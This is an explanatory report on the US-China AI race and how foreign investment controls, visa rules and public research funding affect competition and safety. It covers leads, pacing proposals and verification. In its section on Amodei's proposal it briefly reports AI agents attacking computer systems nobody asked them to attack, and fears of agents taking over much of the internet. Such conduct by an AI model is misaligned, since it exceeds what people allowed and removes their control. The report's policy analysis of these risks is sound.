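# The AI Race and Three Policy Levers on It: Foreign Investment Controls, Visas for AI Talent, and Public Research Funding

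## Who is racing, and what the three policies are meant to do

The AI race is the competition among companies, and among the governments that back them, to be the first to build more capable artificial intelligence. They expect the winner to gain a large reward in profit, military strength or influence over how others use the technology. Critics worry about safety, because a developer that fears losing has a reason to cut short slow safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

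Three of the policies governments can use to influence the AI race affect AI models only indirectly: controls on foreign investment in AI companies, visa rules for the people who build AI, and public funding for AI research. Supporters of each policy hope it will keep their country ahead, and sometimes that it will also make AI safer, but a policy can achieve one of these goals without the other.

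### The competitors and the lead

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 and universities produced one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University. The research group Epoch AI hand-picks the notable models, choosing those it judges to have advanced the state of the art, drawn many citations or mattered historically. American developers produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese developers produced 30.

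The frontier developers, the companies building the most capable current models, are American: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI not far behind. Their Chinese competitors include Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. The contrast matters for policy because a measure that slows one of those dozens does not slow the others.

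The U.S. and Chinese governments are both racing, but perhaps toward different goals. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as the most competent people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite both, and judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The Associated Press, in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), described both countries as still racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about the risks. Both accounts can be right if China wants good commercial models more than a single decisive breakthrough.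 But a country that trains near-frontier models for commerce is well placed to change its aim.

A lead is the distance, in months or in measured capability, between the most advanced developer or country and the next. Epoch AI measures it with a capabilities index that combines the results of many tests into one score. It found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Later estimates fall within that range. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. CAISI is part of one of the two governments in the race, but its estimate agrees with Epoch AI's. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported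 that the gap could be up to nine months, and listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers) among the pressures on Chinese developers.

The race looks much closer on another popular measure. Visitors to the website Arena compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and their votes give each model a rating like a chess player's. In March 2026 the top American model stood at 1,503 and the top Chinese model at 1,464, according to Stanford HAI, which expresses the gap as 2.7 percent. That percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Under the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that the stronger model wins about 56 percent of its matches. By July Moonshot's Kimi K3 had tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, according to Axios (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level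 results*, 2026). In October the state-run newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3 percent and called it the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). If that figure comes from Arena, it is not the lowest on record, because Stanford HAI put the gap at 0.4 percent in February 2025.

The broad test batteries deserve more weight than the votes. Stanford HAI itself cites research suggesting that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the platform. On the test batteries, the American lead in late 2026 is several months, probably four to nine. This estimate covers only publicly available models, and a developer's best internal model may be more advanced.

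The American companies are also racing one another, and the gaps between them are not much larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, up from the previous high of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By Epoch AI's estimate, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead is equal to roughly four months of progress. Anthropic and OpenAI would each still have a close rival even if China stopped competing.

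The gap between the two countries is far wider in investment than in test scores. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to Stanford HAI. This ratio overstates the difference because it leaves out Chinese government guidance funds, which invest public money for both profit and policy and put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Adding that sum to Chinese private investment since 2013 gives about $316 billion, compared with $757 billion of private investment in the United States, a ratio of about 2.4 to 1. This correction is crude because the periods do not match and some deals may appear in both counts. The private figures also omit what large companies spend out of their own revenue and what developers raise on the stock market. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January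 2026 at a value of $7 billion. By mid-July its market value was $65 billion, according to CAISI, on revenue of $105 million the year before.

### What developers need

A frontier developer needs money, researchers, computing power and knowledge of what others have found. Money comes first because it buys much of the rest. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in 2025, and investors worldwide closed 28 AI deals of more than a billion dollars, up from 15 the year before.

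Computing power means specialised chips running in data centres. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and nearly all of it depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China.

The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI. Visa rules are one of several possible causes.

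AI developers can build on published knowledge, including scientific papers, open code and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. China leads the world in the number of AI papers and in citations to them, and it produced 41 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. But companies increasingly keep the most important frontier knowledge to themselves. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing even the size of several of their largest models. Rivals can still gain unpublished know-how through a company's investors or departing employees without paying for it. Economists call this a knowledge spillover, and it is a large part of why governments care who owns a startup and who works there.

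### The three policies

The United States controls both inbound and outbound investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in American companies, including some small stakes by venture funds, to prevent rivals from acquiring sensitive know-how. Since January 2025, a Treasury rule has banned some American investments in Chinese technology companies and required investors to report others, so that American money and advice do not speed up Chinese AI development.

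Visa rules determine which foreign researchers and engineers American developers can hire. The H-1B, the main work visa for skilled employees, has a yearly cap for most private employers. Supporters of looser rules hope to draw talent to the American side, while supporters of tighter rules worry about domestic jobs or about employees taking secrets with them when they leave.

Public AI research funding is government money for research, computing facilities and data, not for buying AI products. It can pay for work that companies neglect, including safety research. The amounts are small compared with private investment. Stanford HAI puts American public contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, and private investors spent 14 times that in 2025 alone.

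| Policy | Money | Researchers | Computing power | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment controls | Direct effect | Little effect | Only through money | Limits what investors learn |
| Visa rules | Little effect | Direct effect | None | Moves with the people |
| Public research funding | Direct effect, mainly outside frontier developers | Trains and pays them | Buys some for researchers | Direct effect, when results are public |

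None of the three policies acts directly on the computing power of frontier developers. An investor's money may end up in chips, and a grant may buy a university laboratory time on a large computer, but neither an investment rule nor a grant programme sets how many chips exist or who may buy them. Export controls on chips, a separate policy, do that. They also complicate the evidence. If Chinese progress slows after an investment rule takes effect, a researcher has to rule out the chip controls, which were in force at the same time, before attributing any of the slowdown to the investment rule.

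### From a rule to safer AI

A policy can change the pace of AI or its direction. Pace is how fast capability advances, such as the 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI compares that with 6 points a year for models without the "reasoning" technique, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. Direction is which abilities and safeguards the work goes into, and a single overall score can hide it. Kimi K3 drew level with leading American models in Arena's text ranking, but British and American government testers found that it did significantly worse than the most recent leading models at cyberattack tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Moonshot may not have chosen that profile, but the cyberattack result is more useful than the ranking to a government concerned about cyberattacks.

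A policy can affect safety through the race only if three things happen in order. The policy has to change an input, such as the money a startup can raise or the researchers it can hire. The changed input has to alter a developer's speed or someone's lead. That change in speed or lead then has to affect how much safety work developers do.

Suppose CFIUS blocks a Chinese fund from buying a small stake in an American AI startup. If the startup raises the same sum from a Californian investor a month later, its funding has hardly changed. But if the fund would have sat in on technical briefings and passed on what it heard, the refusal slows a Chinese competitor and slightly extends the American lead. American developers might use the extra weeks to test their next model more thoroughly, or they might carry on as before, particularly if the rival they fear most is another American company.

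A policy's effect on safety is roughly the product of three numbers: how much the policy changes the input it targets, how many months of lead each unit of that input adds, and how much each month of lead changes the safety work developers do. If any of these is zero, the policy has no effect on safety. If nobody knows whether a longer lead makes developers more or less careful, nobody knows whether the policy helps or harms, even if economists have measured the other two numbers precisely.

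The size of the current US lead gives some reason to doubt that changing a country's inputs changes its speed by much. The United States has had about seven times China's share of new computing power and, in 2025, 23 times its private investment, yet its lead is less than a year. Part of the explanation is that the investment figures leave out a lot of Chinese money. Following also probably costs less than leading, since a follower can read the papers, download the open models and skip the experiments that failed. A modest change in one input therefore seems unlikely to move the lead by much. However, the extra US spending may be what provides the last few months of that lead.

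Public research funding can improve safety more directly than investment controls or visas. A grant for detecting deception in AI models adds to safety research without changing anyone's lead in the race, although a company might then spend less of its own money on the same problem.

Researchers seldom observe the whole sequence from policy to competition to safety work. An economist who counts venture deals before and after a new rule has data on investment, but not on what the startups did about safety. Someone who tracks patents at companies that won or lost in a visa lottery measures only inventive output. Laboratory experiments on racing start with participants who already have a close rival, so they don't test how an investment rule or a visa affects competition. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race to be first risks "a race to the bottom on safety practices", but they argue for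 this link between competition and safety work without measuring it.

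## Two views of the race: stay ahead, or slow down together

People who agree that advanced AI is dangerous still disagree about the value of a US lead. One group wants the United States to stay well ahead of China, so that a democracy reaches the most powerful AI first and has time to make it safe. The other wants the two countries to slow down together, because it sees the race as a large part of the danger. The two groups would therefore judge the three policies differently. For example, the first group would consider an investment rule a success if it delayed Chinese developers by three months, but the second could consider the same rule a failure if it persuaded the Chinese government to put much more effort into the race.

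### The case for staying ahead

The case for staying ahead starts with the power AI could bring. Feith (2026), testifying to the Senate Banking Committee in June, described AI as the future driving force of economic growth, innovation and military affairs, and said that America must win the race with China. Some strategists think a superintelligent AI might make a rival's nuclear weapons useless as a deterrent, either by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by running an impenetrable missile defence, in which case coming second would be worth very little.

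The next premise is that an authoritarian rival will not stop just because others do. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Chinese labs use distillation to stay close behind American ones despite less computing power, and that China is competing to spread its AI around the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who set out the stay-ahead view in *Situational Awareness* (2024), feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Rendall and colleagues reject his conclusion but call this fear reasonable, because superintelligence would make it much easier to coerce and manipulate people.

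The third premise is that the United States should move fast now so that it can slow down later for safety. Aschenbrenner wrote that a healthy lead would give the country "the ability to 'cash in' parts of the lead". It could use some of its months of lead to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, when those systems were improving fastest. The lead would also give it the strength to oversee an international safety regime.

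Anthropic makes a similar case in a paper on where the two countries could stand in 2028. In its first scenario, democracies hold a commanding lead in the quality, use and worldwide distribution of AI. In its second, Chinese developers compete close to the frontier. Anthropic says the outcome depends on whether American policymakers tighten controls on advanced chips, disrupt distillation and speed up the use of AI. Anthropic would also gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its argument but not to dismiss it.

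The Trump administration has adopted the conclusion that the United States should stay ahead, but only part of the reasoning behind it. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race* and treats regulation largely as an obstacle to winning. The America First Investment Policy, a presidential memorandum of February 2025, directs agencies to keep investors tied to China out of American technology and to make investment easier for allies. Neither document proposes using a lead to slow down later. Rendall and colleagues judge that the administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. That is a little harsh on the Action Plan, which recommends government research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

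*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, could be read as support for either view, despite its reputation as a stay-ahead paper. They want the United States to remain competitive, but they expect China to respond if an American project heads for a monopoly. They expect each country to threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects, and they hope this threat will hold both back. They also warn that officials in a close race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

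### The case for slowing down together

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh set out an early version of this view in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished three dangers: talking about a race, running one, and someone winning it. Later writers have mostly added detail to these three points.

Racing is dangerous because careless development is faster than careful development. Rendall and colleagues argue that if each side places enormous value on arriving first, both will have less time for alignment and will move people and money away from it. Both sides will also keep more secrets, which makes joint safety research and public debate harder. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. One misaligned superintelligence could be enough to determine the outcome for everyone,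 so that outcome may depend on the least cautious developer.

People disagree about how much safety measures slow AI development. Anthropic, commenting on the Action Plan, wrote that strong protections help it build better and more reliable systems, "far from slowing innovation". It had just activated extra safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse with the release of Claude Opus 4. Its claim may be true of safeguards a company can add to a finished product, but it is less likely to hold when a developer has to delay training its next model because nobody understands the current one.

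The argument that the race could lead to war doesn't depend on AI escaping human control. Inspectors can count missiles and aircraft, but tests of AI capabilities are imprecise, so two governments could each believe they were ahead. If both armed forces had automated more of their work, leaders would have less time to decide in a crisis. A country that was falling behind might also hand some nuclear decisions to machines, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" launch system. The United States and China could already go to war over Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based.

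*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the first premise of the stay-ahead argument undermines its conclusion. If the first country to build superintelligence gains decisive power, its rival has a strong reason to attack before that happens. If being first doesn't bring decisive power, the reason for racing at any cost disappears. This is a good argument, but its first half is weaker than it looks, because both countries have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues themselves find it hard to imagine either starting a war over apparently harmless computing work. They add that this could change if one side could see the other's AI improving itself very quickly.

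If the United States wins the race, its monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. Defenders of the stay-ahead view can reply that courts, elections and a free press make this less likely in the United States than in China. But those institutions check rulers partly because rulers need many people to cooperate, and capable AI could reduce that need in any country.

The last part of the case is that talk of a race may help cause one. Paul Triolo writes in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, that much American policy rests on the story that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence wins, because they will use the advantage strategically. Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that American actors have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues fear that this story could come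 true by convincing the Chinese government that it has to race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) write in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that a country is more likely to speed up when it values arriving first above the risks it perceives.

There is some evidence against the strong version of this claim. Americans have talked loudly about a race since at least 2018, yet Rendall and colleagues find in 2026 that China does not appear bent on one. Either the talk takes effect slowly or it matters less than they fear. Beijing probably learns more about American officials' intentions from what they do, particularly with chip controls, than from what they say.

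*Against Racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, reaches much the same conclusions about war, secrecy and lost time for safety. Both men also co-wrote the paper with Rendall, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent support.

### Amodei's proposal: slow down and keep the lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a combination of the two views in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He feared that within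 six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its training process as well as its finished models. Banks already host government supervisors in a similar way. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone.

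He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive anyone well or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from the extra months. Researchers can now learn from current models both what can go wrong and how to fix it. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that other company leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, soon voiced support. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had already signed a letter in July asking the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research group.

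Critics have attacked the proposal from two directions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower race. A leading company can benefit from rules that keep every company in its current position. This is a reason for a government or an independent body to set the limits, but it doesn't show that the limits are a bad idea.

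Lifland (2026) thinks Amodei asks for too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, he calls for the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would have American developers resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

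In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He asks instead for a law with five elements. It would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators a place inside the company. It would also set speed limits so that recursive self-improvement never becomes complete, and slow frontier development as a whole. He wants the United States to seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. He therefore accepts the second premise of the stay-ahead view and most of the slow-together view's account of the danger.

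### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Chinese official texts also call for both leadership and cooperation. The State Council's 2017 AI development plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Chinese government's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for international cooperation on safety and opposes using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to hold other countries back. China thus officially favours joint rules and opposes the export controls that Amodei wants to keep. Neither text announces a race to superintelligence, though a government might keep such a plan secret.

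Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, lists AI seventh. The two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

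The American version calls the same forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both texts. The name is misleading because Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", uses "super intelligence" for all AI. The governments did not agree to negotiate about superintelligence in its usual sense. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but Xinhua's text uses "AI".

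The September agreement on AI neither limits the training or release of models nor provides for inspections. Within days, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026) and instead announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety, and that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two leaders as still far apart on international rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then gave the most specific account of any result,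 saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

The incident channel and the military principle address the risk of accidental war. They would be useful even if both countries kept developing AI at full speed. The two governments have not agreed on anything specific about the pace of development, and the tighter chip limits suggest that the United States is still trying to extend its lead during the talks.

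### Can a lead be spent on safety?

The leader in the race can gain as much time for safety work as its lead is long, whether it slows down or stops. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China and slows to half speed, while China continues at full speed. China catches up after 14 months, during which American developers have made seven months' worth of progress, so they have gained seven months for safety work. If they stop altogether, China catches up after seven months, and they have again gained seven. In general, a lead of L months lasts L/(1 − s) months if the leader moves at a fraction s of full speed, and the time gained is L months whatever s is.

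The current American lead is probably four to nine months. That is shorter than the extra year or two Amodei wants, and shorter than the many years of slowdown Lifland thinks it would take to make the risk very small. Lifland concludes that the United States probably needs a deal with China.

People who want to stay ahead have two good replies. First, the United States can lengthen its lead, which is the purpose of the chip controls and the measures against distillation. Second, if AI systems soon do most alignment research, one month with those systems could achieve more than a year without them, so the country should save its lead until then. But Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI in this way nebulous, and it would be risky to rely on AI systems to solve alignment before anyone knows how to check whether those same systems are aligned.

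The formula may also underestimate how long the American lead would last, because it assumes that Chinese developers would keep their speed if American ones slowed down. If much of China's progress comes from copying American models, as Chhabra suggests, fewer American releases would slow Chinese developers too.

A harder problem is that no single organisation controls the American lead. The leading American developers are only months apart, so a company that slowed down alone would lose its place to an American rival long before a Chinese one caught up. Amodei's second step, coordination among developers in democratic countries, therefore has to come before anyone can use the national lead to slow down. The government would also have to want to slow down. Aschenbrenner assumed that Washington would regard a safety regime as an important goal, but an administration whose stated aim is dominance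 may not.

### Can either side verify restraint?

A weakness of the slow-together view is that a country could promise to slow down but continue in secret to gain the advantage of arriving first. AI software is easy to copy and hide, and a developer may keep its best model inside the company for months. Fudenberg and Koh find in a formal model that such hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain.

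Supporters answer that inspectors can monitor the hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a newsletter article, argues that verification tools would let both countries pace AI without naively trusting each other, as similar tools did for nuclear weapons. TSMC's near-monopoly gives inspectors one place to start counting chips, and frontier models need large data centres, which use a great deal of electricity. Counting chips would be easier than learning what they were computing. IFP advises the US government to use its new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which seems a sensible first task, since the two governments have so far promised only to exchange views there.

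Verification can be useful without being perfect, as long as it exposes cheating before the cheater gains too much. If China broke a deal and worked at full speed while the United States kept to half speed, a seven-month American lead would give inspectors up to 14 months to notice. But the United States could not also use that lead for safety work. If the United States cheated, China would have no lead to protect it and would fall further behind from the first day, so reliable inspection matters even more to China than to the United States.

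The same asymmetry affects whether a deal is possible. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese development to get a mutual one. Amodei's plan is open to this objection because it asks China to coordinate while the United States keeps both its lead and its export controls. Washington could trade the controls for restraint, but that would mean giving up part of what supporters of staying ahead want to protect.

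Hardware inspection will also become less effective over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available computers. Counting chips could support a slowdown for some years, but nobody knows for how long. However, some forms of cooperation don't require inspection. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have harmed Americans too. Either country in the AI race could publish its alignment methods for the same reason.

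### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to factual questions to which the two sides give different answers.

| Question | Stay-ahead answer | Slow-together answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does arriving first bring decisive, lasting power? | Yes, or close to it | Perhaps not, and if it does, rivals may fight to prevent it |
| Would China race whatever the United States did? | Yes | Its choice depends partly on American conduct |
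| How much extra time does safety need? | An amount that a wide lead can cover | Possibly many years |
| Would a leader spend its lead on safety? | A responsible one would | Competition and politics make it unlikely |
| Could inspectors catch a cheat in time? | Not reliably enough to depend on | Probably, while frontier AI needs large data centres |

The third question matters most for investment controls, visas and research grants. If safety needs only a few more months, a policy that lengthens the American lead by two or three months could make a real difference, provided developers use the time. If safety needs many years, no plausible change in funding or hiring will produce a long enough lead, and these policies may matter more because they make an agreement with China easier or harder to reach.

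## Two views of the policies: open exchange, and public steering

People who share a view of the race can still disagree about the three policies. Supporters of open exchange want foreign money and foreign researchers to enter more easily, because they think the leading country draws much of its strength from abroad. Supporters of public steering want governments to pay for the safety work and basic research that companies neglect, through grants or by building AI themselves. Someone who wants the United States to win the race could accept both positions, and so could someone who wants the race to slow down. Sceptics reply that companies now spend so much on AI that none of the three policies can make much difference.

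### The case for open exchange

The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so most of the best AI researchers are probably born elsewhere. Jeremy Neufeld directs immigration policy at the research group IFP. In *Keeping our Promises* (2026), his testimony to a committee of Congress, he credits immigrants, who make up about 16 percent of the US population, with 32 percent of American innovation since 1976 and with founding 60 percent of the country's top AI startups. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites estimates that about 72 percent of elite AI researchers earned their first degrees outside the United States.

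These shares show who did the work, but not what would have happened without them. If the government had refused a founder a visa, someone else might have built a similar company with the same investors' money. Neufeld also gives the example of Erdal Arikan, a Turkish scientist trained at Caltech and MIT who wanted to stay in the United States but could not get a green card, the permit for permanent residence. He went home and invented polar codes, a way of correcting errors in transmitted data, which Chinese companies then used in 5G networks. The United States lost a scientist it had already trained, but Neufeld goes too far in believing that it would lead in 5G if Arikan had stayed. Arikan published his method, so engineers in Shenzhen could have read it wherever he lived.

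Other countries are competing for the same people. China's Thousand Talents Plan recruited leading researchers, mostly Chinese people returning from abroad. After American authorities arrested some participants, the program continued under the name Qiming. The five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026 includes an immigration system for high-tech talent.

Neufeld favors a selective form of open exchange, meant to keep the United States ahead. He would give a new government talent office 80 green cards a year for scientists it finds and vets. In a longer paper, Neufeld (2025) blames inflexible rules for a green-card backlog of more than a million, which keeps many workers in less productive jobs and discourages others from coming.

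The argument for foreign capital is similar. In *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?*, Paine, Townsend and Xu (2025) describe what startups can lose when they have to turn foreign investors away. Some foreign funds may accept more risk than American ones or wait longer for a return, and their early money can attract domestic investors later. They also bring contacts in their home markets. Because venture funds often invest together, an American fund that loses its usual Chinese partner may invest less too. Paine, Townsend and Xu conclude that American screening has harmed many startups besides those that Chinese investors would have funded.

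AI startups can probably bear this loss better than most, because American investors are eager to fund them. Not all the foreign money comes from rivals, either. The Japanese company SoftBank, for example, is a partner in Stargate, the data-centre project it announced with OpenAI and Oracle. So the general argument for foreign capital doesn't by itself show that the government shouldn't screen Chinese capital.

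Open exchange might also make AI safer. If racing makes joint safety research harder, as Rendall and colleagues argue, then contact between researchers should make it easier, and might lead each side to expect the same precautions of the other. Researchers can read published safety papers without a visa, so contact matters mainly for what papers leave out, such as how to run a difficult test well or whether a rival's results can be trusted. Researchers who talk often enough to share this knowledge may also share methods for building more capable models.

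### The security reply

Critics of open exchange respond that the channels that bring in money and people also let know-how out. Paine and colleagues illustrate this with Kateeva, which MIT-trained scientists founded in 2008 to make printers for high-quality display screens. American funds backed it at first, but by the mid-2010s many venture investors preferred software to expensive manufacturing. In 2016 Kateeva raised $88 million in a round led by Chinese investors, including the large display makers BOE and TCL. A 2019 loan gave its Chinese backers more control. Founders and senior engineers began to leave, and important manufacturing work and intellectual property appeared to move to China.

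Both sides can cite this story. Kateeva might have failed sooner without the Chinese money, in which case a refusal would have protected the technology by letting the company go under. But Kateeva had little reason to turn the money down for the country's sake. A startup that accepts a foreign investor gets all the money, while other people suffer most of the harm if a rival country gains a military advantage.

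The security reply applies less well to visas. A blocked investor never learns the startup's secrets, but a researcher who is refused permanent residence after six years in American laboratories leaves with what they learned there. Visa restrictions may therefore protect know-how when they apply at entry but can send it abroad when they apply later. The danger of employees passing on secrets while they stay is real, but a visa quota is a poor way to identify those who do.

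Investment screening also covers only one of the routes by which knowledge can travel. Others include hacking, academic collaboration and ordinary business partnerships, and closing one route may increase the use of the others. Paine and colleagues therefore recommend combining screening with other measures, such as export controls.

The benefits of security rules are hard to measure because some of the most important ones can't be observed. An investor who expects a refusal may never make an offer, and nobody can count the weapons a rival failed to build. In an economic model that Paine and colleagues review, the best policy depends on how much leaks cost national security. If the cost is 2.3 percent of GDP, a figure based on past American spending on nuclear deterrence, the government may benefit from raising barriers to foreign corporate investors. If it is much smaller, the government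 should lower them. Nobody knows the true figure, and for AI it could lie well outside this range.

Supporters of open exchange would have to reconsider if startups quickly replaced the investors they lost, on similar terms, or if American research continued undisturbed after the United States turned away foreign researchers. Supporters of tighter controls should change their minds if Chinese developers kept pace just as well after losing access to American startups.

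### The case for public steering

A developer that skips a month of safety testing gets the full benefit of the time saved but shares the added danger with everyone else, which economists would call a hazard externality. Developers therefore tend to do less safety work than the public would want, even when their leaders care about safety. Basic research has a similar problem, because a company that makes a discovery can seldom charge for everything others learn from it.

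Governments have long filled part of this gap. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, points out that the National Science Foundation (NSF) spent decades funding research that helped produce modern AI. Liu (2026) reports in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that Ramzanali welcomes new federal money for AI in science but thinks it cannot replace the work of the NSF, which President Trump's latest budget would cut sharply.

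In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that public projects should accelerate the helpful abilities of AI as well as hold back the dangerous ones. This is difficult because the same ability can be both helpful and dangerous. For example, a system that finds flaws in software helps the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them.

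Grants leave the most important decisions about frontier models to companies, so some supporters of public steering want a public laboratory. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds in a mathematical model that "cautious public entry" can sometimes improve welfare. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) explains that a government project that puts safety first would offer a safer path to advanced AI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. The model also suggests that extra competitors usually make a race more dangerous, so the public project would have to be cautious enough to offset the danger it adds by entering.

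A public laboratory that did only safety research would avoid that problem but might lack the models it needed to study. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) raised this objection and added that such a laboratory might draw safety researchers away from frontier developers, where they could do more good. The lack of models would be less of a problem if developers gave outsiders the deep access that Amodei has proposed.

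### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

CERN is the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, which many countries fund together because none wanted to pay for its machines alone. People now use its name for very different AI projects. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites a Simon Institute count of 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the name.

The most detailed European plan is Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, published early in 2025. The think tank wants a public institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would have its own research teams and fund outside groups. A board of member countries would control it, and separate expert boards would oversee its mission and its release of new systems. Membership would at first be open to EU countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The first three years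 would cost €30–35 billion, which Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment* compares to a third of the EU's seven-year research programme.

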